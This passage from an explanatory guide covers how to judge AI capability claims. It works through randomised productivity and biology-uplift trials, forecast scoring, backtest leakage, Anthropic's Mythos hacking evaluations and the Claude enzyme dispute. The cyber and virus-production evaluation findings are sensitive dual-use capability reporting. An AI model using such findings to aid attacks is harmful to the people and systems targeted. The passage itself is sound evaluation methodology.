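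People have also worked through the argument. By October 28, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. These follow-ups are stronger evidence that the proof is correct than a report that someone read the paper and found no errors, because it's hard to simplify an argument without noticing that a step fails. The Computational Complexity post says its author hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis had been refuted.

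Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It helps that the reviewers didn't all want the same answer. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams says he had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human to disprove it. The reviewers are unpaid and free to publish what they find, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Enter.co reports that they warned people not to treat their participation as certification, and that they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which it agreed to publish.

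The group doesn't seem to have announced a verdict by early December 2026, when Eurasia Review was still describing the results as claims. But in late November, Siggy (2026) was already explaining the argument to general readers as a disproof, in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is very probably false, given two formal proofs and two simplified versions by specialists. It is much less clear what the refutation shows about OpenAI's model. Enter.co reports that, according to OpenAI, the model found the proof on October 16 and Lean verified it the next day. Those dates don't show how many other problems the model had failed on or what guidance people gave it, though the raw data might.

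## Randomised trials and forecasts that resolve later

A proof checker can't verify most practical advice, but its results can still be observed. If a model tells an engineer how to repair a pump, people may not know whether the advice was the best available, but they can see whether the pump runs afterwards. An evaluator can use outcomes like this in two ways. She can compare people who have the system with people who don't, or record predictions and later check them against what happens.

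### Comparing people with and without the system

In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers decide by lot who gets access to something. Suppose 200 engineers each have to repair a pump.

1. The evaluator decides in advance what counts as success, say a pump that runs for an hour without leaking.
2. She draws lots to choose 100 engineers who may use the model. The other 100 have only their usual manuals.
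3. Someone who doesn't know which engineers had the model tests the pumps.
4. With the model, 60 engineers succeed. Without it, 45 do. The difference is 15 percentage points.

An evaluator can draw lots to decide which engineers use a model, then compare the two groups' repairs without grading any of the model's answers. If the engineers chose for themselves, the most skilled might pick the model, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's. Drawing lots leaves such differences to chance. Fixing the outcome measure in advance, as in preregistration, prevents the evaluator from switching to speed or satisfaction if the repairs disappoint her.

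Chance could still explain some of the 15 points. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that it contains the true effect in 95% of trials. Here the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 7 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. The model probably helps, but the evaluator can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

She has also measured the effect of access to the model, which isn't the same as the model's ability. An excellent model has no effect if the engineers ignore it, and a mediocre one may help by prompting them to check the obvious.

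### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. The programmers listed real jobs from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. They completed 246 jobs. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

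For a job that takes an hour without AI, the programmers expected to need about 46 minutes with AI (24% less time). After the study, they believed AI had cut the time to about 48 minutes (20% less). It had actually taken them about 71 minutes (19% more). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 37 minutes.

The programmers defined each job before the coin flip, so splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code couldn't make AI look productive. The estimate of 19% more time is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The simple ratio of average times would have given 34%, but the coin flips happened to assign somewhat harder jobs to AI, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

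Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from large, mature projects that the programmers knew very well. AI could easily save time in a small new project or in unfamiliar code. The study also gives a more general reason for caution about testimony, because the programmers had just worked both with and without AI and still misjudged its effect by 39 percentage points. METR (2026) still runs surveys because they are cheap and can address otherwise intractable questions, but it treats them as a flawed complement to other evidence.

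### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results and warned readers not to rely on them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
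| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

More programmers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs that each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 50 of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 600, a saving of 40%. But she doesn't want to risk having to do the first kind without AI, so she submits only 10 of those to the trial, along with all 50 of the others. AI reduces the total for the submitted jobs from 600 hours to 520, a saving of 13%. Fair coin flips decide which submitted jobs she does with AI, so the trial's estimate is correct for those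 jobs, but it is far too low for her work as a whole.

Some programmers also failed to finish jobs that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a separate problem because it makes the comparison unreliable even among the submitted jobs. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each job took.

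METR thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up, and by more than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that randomise people instead of tasks. Randomising people would stop them from withholding their favourite tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, since half would have to give up AI altogether.

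### Novices in a biology laboratory

Model developers worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a beginner could use a model's advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

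The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the order. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

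The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a registered one. But other results also suggest that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with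 AI than without it.

This result supports neither a company's claim that its models give novices no help nor a critic's claim that they transform what novices can do. Someone assessing AI as a laboratory tutor might reasonably conclude that it probably offers a modest improvement, but someone responsible for preventing an epidemic has to take the upper end of the interval seriously, because an effect of 2.6 would matter.

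The trial also doesn't show how much the novices were limited by the way they used AI. Two fifths of the group with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have given the model a lot of useful information. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A group with better training in using AI might have done better, though people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells.

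### Which output should count?

Even with a sound comparison, the answer depends on what the evaluator counts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. His measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for others to review.

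| What to count, early 2025 to April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company | 3.1 times as many |
| Pull requests per active programmer | 2.1 times as many |
| Estimated effect of AI, comparing each programmer with their own past | 1.7 times as many |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.5 times as many |

He and colleagues prefer the last figure. Nobody assigned AI at random, so they compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. This removes fixed differences between people, but not the effect of someone becoming more ambitious in the month she adopts AI. Two stricter methods, which average over all the months after adoption, give increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and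 colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

A target also gives people a reason to inflate the measure, for example by splitting work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so that doesn't seem to have happened. But the target didn't count the work of reviewing this code. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality, although faults that take longer to appear wouldn't show up yet.

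In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software beyond the writing of code, to its release and use. They matched each of more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI tools with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting every kind of AI tool raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

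The contrast between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, still far more than 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining human work, such as reviewing and testing, which AI had not sped up as much. They can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

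METR (2026) did a similar calculation for researchers at Anthropic. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and AI multiplies their output of code by 8. A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, raises this 8 to the power of the share of time spent on coding, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. If the AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code increases only fourfold and research output doubles.

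Other measures can give higher estimates. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The author regards this as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is much smaller. One likely reason is that people give agents tasks they would never have spent a day on themselves.

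"AI triples output" and "AI raises output by 30%" can both be accurate if "output" refers to different outcomes. The outcome measured should be close to what customers use if the claim is about economic value, and close to the code if it is about coding ability.

### Scoring predictions

A trial requires a system that people can already use. When people disagree about what AI will be able to do later, each side can commit to a prediction and wait. Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, then defines "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also criticises Anthropic for making no intermediate predictions, which would have let people compare the two views before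 the deadline.

The Brier score, used earlier to compare models' forecasts, can also score people's forecasts. For a single event, it is the squared error of the forecast.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |
| 0.3 | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. If the event happens, the first forecaster gets the lower, and so better, Brier score. But this is weak evidence for the first forecaster's view, because the event is only three times as probable on that view as on the other, and so multiplies the odds between them by only 3. Over many events with a true chance of 30%, the forecaster who says 0.3 would average a score of 0.21, and the one who says 0.9 would average 0.57.

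The closer two forecasters' views are, the more events it takes to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose one always says 70%, another always says 50%, and the events happen 70% of the time. The first forecaster has about a 65% chance of being ahead after 10 events, 92% after 50 and 98% after 100. These figures assume the events are independent, which is rarely true of forecasts about AI. One good new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, so a dozen correct predictions may provide little more evidence than one.

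Scoring a forecast against a single deadline can also mislead. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36, while a sceptic who had said 1% would score 0.0001. Then in September 2026 OpenAI published a later model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The sceptic made the better forecast about 2025, but McLau may have had the better idea of where AI was heading. Asking both for probabilities at several deadlines would have captured this difference.

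### Too slow and too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In an earlier study, the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

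The experts were clearly wrong about this number, but it comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. Its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. A reader also commented that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, although none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do.

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as its own scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI reaching about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified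 was well behind. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

The group had a conflict of interest in grading its own predictions, though its verdict went against its own scenario. Its choices of method still affect the result. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on an error in a graph. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the group's 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line it had published. The 0.66 figure is better for judging how far to trust the group's public forecasts, because people saw the published line, while 1.04 is more relevant to whether the underlying model is any good.

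The SWE-bench prediction also shows how a bad answer key can spoil a forecast. OpenAI's later audit implied that a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84%, so the predicted 85% was barely attainable without such knowledge. This doesn't account for a miss of more than 10 points, but the predicted score would have been hard to reach even if AI had progressed as fast as the scenario assumed.

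The experts' underestimates and AI 2027's overestimates don't contradict each other, since they come from different people and mostly different measures. The same people can also err in both directions. Respondents to a survey cited by the AI Futures Project predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two.

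Results like these can separate rival views only if the views lead to different forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But it also notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still think such intelligence is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it, so a high score wouldn't count against their view. Before choosing a question, an evaluator should ask each side for its forecast and drop the question if the forecasts are the same.

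### Testing forecasters on the past

Waiting for forecasts to resolve is slow, so researchers often test a model's forecasting ability with a *backtest*. They ask it about events that happened after its training data ended, as though those events were still in the future, and score its answers immediately. The score doesn't measure forecasting ability if the model can find out what happened.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that search results can reveal later events even when the search engine is restricted to earlier dates. One example is an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Even if it didn't mention the attack, a model could infer from the article's presence in the results that something unusual had happened.

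A few leaked answers can affect scores more than real differences in skill. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leaks, but it has access to the answers to 10% of the questions. It scores 0 on those, and its average improves by 0.02 to 0.18. When Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on stock returns, the gap between the best and worst was only 0.019.

Questions can also leak their answers. A backtest set in 2024 and scored in 2026 might include the question "Will this bridge collapse before 2040?" Nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040, so the question can be in the test only if the bridge has already collapsed. A model could answer "yes" without knowing anything about bridges. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring.

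Questions written from news reports have a similar bias, because newspapers report things that happened much more often than things that, as expected, didn't. If the answer to 70% of the questions in a set is "yes", a model that always says 70% will score 0.21. That beats the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%, though it has shown no ability to tell which events are more likely. The bias also affects which topics the questions cover. Journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so someone writing questions from later articles probably won't ask about its sales the following year. A forecaster working before the shutdown could have been asked many such questions.

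Live forecasts avoid these leaks if someone records the questions and predictions before the outcomes exist. Whoever picks the questions can still favour one side, for example by asking only about benchmarks that are improving quickly.

### Results about a system that people have replaced

The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end, too late for the trial to show much about its effect. Companies have released several generations of models since, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

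An old trial can still serve as a baseline. If newer models are at least as helpful as older ones, the effect in 2025 is a rough lower bound on the effect today. That assumption is plausible but not certain, since a company may add safeguards that make a newer model refuse more often. The bound is also not very useful when the interval around the 2025 effect is as wide as 0.74 to 2.62.

Evaluators can shorten the delay by keeping the tasks, pass marks and analysis ready to repeat a trial within weeks of a model's release. They can also ask forecasters to predict the new model's result before the trial starts. These forecasts are available immediately, and the trial later shows how accurate they were. In the biology trial, forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and their predictions would have been a poor substitute for the experiment.

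Repeating a trial gets harder as people come to depend on AI. In early 2025, METR could find programmers who were willing to do half their tasks without it, but within a year many of them were unwilling to.

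## Judging a capability claim made in public

Most people who hear about a new AI capability can't run the model. They have an announcement, some press coverage and a few experts who disagree. They can still judge the claim by following these steps, which take an hour or two.

1. Find the primary document and copy out the exact claim. If it contains several claims, separate them.
2. Look for what the company disclosed about attempts, failures, human help and cost, and what it compared the system with.
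3. Find out who else had access to the system.
4. Ask whether any of those people would have published an unfavourable result.
5. Consider what everyone involved stands to gain, including the critics.
6. Give each claim a probability, and write down what evidence would change it.

### How much an announcement tells us

Suppose a company announces that its new model is a major leap. A reader had thought there was a 20% chance of a leap and an 80% chance of an ordinary improvement. She thinks the company would make this announcement 95% of the time after a leap and 80% of the time after an ordinary improvement. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the probability of a leap rises only from 20% to 23%.

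If the company would announce a leap whether or not there was one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a leap stays at 20%. A motive to exaggerate makes the announcement less informative, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A reader who drops from 20% to 5% because "they would say that" is treating the company as almost five times as likely to announce a leap when there wasn't one as when there was.

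An announcement is more informative if it includes something the company could hardly have produced without a leap in capability. Suppose it comes with a working program that outsiders can run, and the company would have such a program 60% of the time after a leap and 5% after an ordinary improvement. The program is then 12 times as likely after a leap, which raises the probability of a leap from 20% to 75%.

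### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Critics called this hype, and the public couldn't test the model to find out.

The primary document is a long technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, in which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser". A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. The post makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that Mythos is far better than earlier models at writing exploits, that it finds vulnerabilities which people and other tools have missed, and that it has already found thousands of serious ones.

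Carlini and colleagues disclose quite a lot in their post. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they made about a thousand runs at a total cost of just under $20,000. They say nobody helped the model after an opening prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They also report that Mythos found a flaw in software that separates customers' programs in the cloud but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

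In a comparison using flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

This comparison drew the most criticism. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are overrated, collected objections from security researchers. One of them, Philo Groves, noted that the Firefox attack worked only with common security features turned off and used flaws that Opus had found, according to *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* on Cal Newport's website. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on Davi Ottenheimer's security blog, quotes similar statements from Anthropic's safety report on the model. The test imitated part of Firefox without the *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the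 computer. The safety report also shows that Mythos relied almost entirely on two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model's rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%.

The objections are correct, and Mythos did not break into ordinary copies of Firefox 181 times. But they don't explain why it did so much better than Opus 4.6, which succeeded less than 1% of the time on much the same test, with the same two flaws available. Marcus concluded that Anthropic had to some degree played the public, but also that its demonstration showed a need for better preparation.

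The claim about thousands of serious vulnerabilities had weaker support. Professional reviewers had checked only 198 reports, and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sent reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 weren't a random sample of its findings. In later figures quoted by Ottenheimer, reviewers had checked about 1,750 reports and confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real and 1,094 (63%) as serious. That supports "more than a thousand" rather than "thousands", though reviewers hadn't yet reached most of the reports. The number of fixes depends on how quickly people repair software, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws exist, though Ottenheimer finds it damning that the figures mention only 75.

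More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't responsibly publish the details. For some vulnerabilities, they published a *hash* of a document instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document's contents, and it changes if anyone edits them. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it existed in April. This makes bluffing risky, but in April no reader could tell whether the document described a working exploit.

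Anthropic (2026) gave the model to organisations including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the Linux Foundation through its Project Glasswing programme. Some of them were also investors in Anthropic, so their praise isn't independent. The most useful outsider was the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier models in the same way and was willing to publish failures.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate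 could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. It failed a second simulation, set at an industrial site.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for triggering alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it didn't know whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also expected Mythos to do better with a larger budget. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version tested a month later finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial site in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could easily be luck, but the success on the industrial site was new.

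Everyone had something to gain. Anthropic wanted customers and investors, although it also gave up revenue by holding the model back. The institute depends on companies for early access, and a serious threat makes its work look more important. Marcus has spent years predicting that language models will disappoint. These motives are a reason to prefer evidence that someone published against their own interest, such as the institute's report of a failure or Anthropic's admission about the sandbox.

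Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as good as an early version of Mythos but clearly worse than the version Anthropic gave its partners, so sceptics who had said the two models were equally good were only partly right.

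The evidence about finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their average for 2025. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier tools. However, those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been almost nothing left to find.

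The probabilities in this table are judgements, and other readers could reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Probability on evidence to June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| It writes exploits much better than earlier models | 95% | A flaw shared by several of the newer benchmarks |
| On equal budgets, it finds far more vulnerabilities than earlier models | 50% | A test of both on the same unexamined code, with equal spending |
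| It can break into well-defended networks by itself | 35% | The institute's planned tests with active defenders |

So the charge of hype is mostly wrong about the first claim and can't yet be decided for the other two.

### An enzyme with two discoverers

Checking the wording matters even more in the second case. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and it also has a pattern of repeated DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the discovery might be a new way to edit genes. The company's scientists wrote more modestly that their AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

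The system is a set of genes in *jumbo phages*, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. One gene appears to produce a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences are next to that gene. Anthropic called the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

Anthropic disclosed that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic said people contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments. It gave the agents five examples of the enzyme but didn't publish the exact prompts. It described the work as one of its first research programmes in biology but didn't say how many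 others had found nothing, and we probably wouldn't have heard of this one either if it had found nothing.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same systems for four years and had told Claude about them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with the model. The dispute involves three easily confused questions.

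The repeats are almost certainly real, and they do produce RNA. Anthropic's agents found this RNA in data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, and the company's scientists found it again when they put the repeats into *E. coli*. Mestre's complaint is further evidence, since he wouldn't claim credit for a pattern he thought was an error. But Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* points out that nobody has shown that the supposed enzyme is active, or that it uses the RNA. The suggestion of gene editing is a guess. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results interesting but preliminary.

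**Is it new?** The finding was apparently new to the published literature, but not to specialists. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent on reverse transcriptases that included the ones he had found. Anthropic says Claude's main contribution was to identify the repeats and the partner protein, which Mestre says his team did more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, supports Mestre's account and says many people in the field know about these systems. Mestre has an interest in being first and is named as a co-inventor on the patent filing, but Shipman's support and the messages reporters reviewed make his account credible.

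Mestre clearly made the discovery first. It's uncertain whether Claude made it independently or with the help of what he had told it. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't read them. Outsiders can't check this, and it's worth asking exactly which models and accounts the statement covers, because Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it could train on chats from users who allow it.

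In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude looking directly at the DNA and noticing the unusual repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude recognised the pattern in the data, though earlier training may still have made it more likely to look in the right place.

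Mestre was struck that both teams had used the same 2022 experiment. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that Mestre's information had reached Claude. She thinks Claude would have used that experiment 90% of the time if it had his information, and 50% of the time if it didn't, because few experiments have measured RNA in bacteria infected by these viruses. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises her probability to about 17%. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, since people in the field do similar things.

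An independent auditor could get better evidence by searching Claude's training data for "jumbotron", the nickname Mestre's team used. Anthropic could also run a positive control by finding biologists with unpublished discoveries they have never mentioned to Claude, and testing whether its agents can find those too. If the agents found several, it would matter much less whether they had help with this one.

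### How researchers mislead themselves

People with nothing to sell can still exaggerate what AI does. Nick McGreivy, who trained as a physicist at Princeton, wrote in 2025 that he had been misled by published research on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique he had hoped to use to solve the equations of plasma physics faster. The published results looked excellent, but when he tried the technique, it worked poorly on even simple equations. He concluded that the literature looked so good partly because researchers seldom publish their failures.

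He and Ammar Hakim then reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and similar systems. They found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 (79%) had used a *weak baseline*, meaning that they had compared the AI with an unnecessarily poor version of the alternative.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI solver takes 1 second and has an error of 1%.

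| Standard method used for comparison | Its error | Its time | Apparent speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old method on a very fine grid | 0.01% | 100 seconds | 100 times |
| The same method on a coarser grid | 1% | 4 seconds | 4 times |
| The best available method | 1% | 0.5 seconds | None; AI takes twice as long |

The first comparison is unfair because the standard method is doing a much more accurate calculation. McGreivy and Hakim therefore ask researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to use an efficient standard method. Researchers can break both rules without dishonesty, because they spend far more time improving their own method than setting up the standard one.

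Some of the AI methods in those 60 papers (79%) might still have won a fair comparison. The figure also covers only one field and depends on the reviewers' judgment of which baselines were weak. But a reader can apply the same test to any claim by asking what a competent person would use instead. For example, Anthropic says its enzyme search would have taken an expert weeks or months, but that expert would have used software too. A comparison with a specialist who has good conventional search programs and the same budget would be more informative.

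### A trial on the buyer's own documents

Someone deciding whether to buy an AI product can test it instead of only reading about it. Suppose a vendor offers a company software that detects whether a supply contract lets the supplier raise its prices, and claims 94% accuracy. The company can compare it with the obvious baseline, a general-purpose model with a carefully written prompt, which may cost much less.

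1. The buyer picks 200 of her own contracts at random. She writes down what counts as a price-rise clause and how much better the product must be to justify its price.
2. She runs the product and the general model on all 200, without showing the vendor the contracts or the answers in advance.
3. They agree on 170 contracts and disagree on 30.
4. She sends the 30 to two contract lawyers, mixed with 40 chosen at random from the 170. The lawyers work separately and see only the contracts, so they don't know which system gave which answer or which contracts are in dispute. They discuss any contract on which they differ.

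Suppose the lawyers side with the product on 21 of the 30 disagreements and with the general model on 9. When the systems agree on a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference in their accuracy. The product is therefore ahead by 12 contracts in 200, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points.

The lawyers read the 40 other contracts to catch errors that both systems make. If both systems are right on 38 of them, the product's overall accuracy is about 91%, and the general model's is about 85%. But with a sample of 40, the product's true accuracy could plausibly be from 81% to 95%, so the vendor's 94% might be correct. The lawyers have read 70 contracts instead of 200, and the buyer has learned much more about which system is better than about how accurate either one is.

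She should also look at the kinds of error, because a missed price rise may cost far more than a false alarm. Some questions, such as whether a clause is "unusual", are matters of judgement. If the two lawyers disagree about a quarter of the contracts before discussing them, a 6-point difference between two systems means very little.

### Too much hype or too much dismissal?

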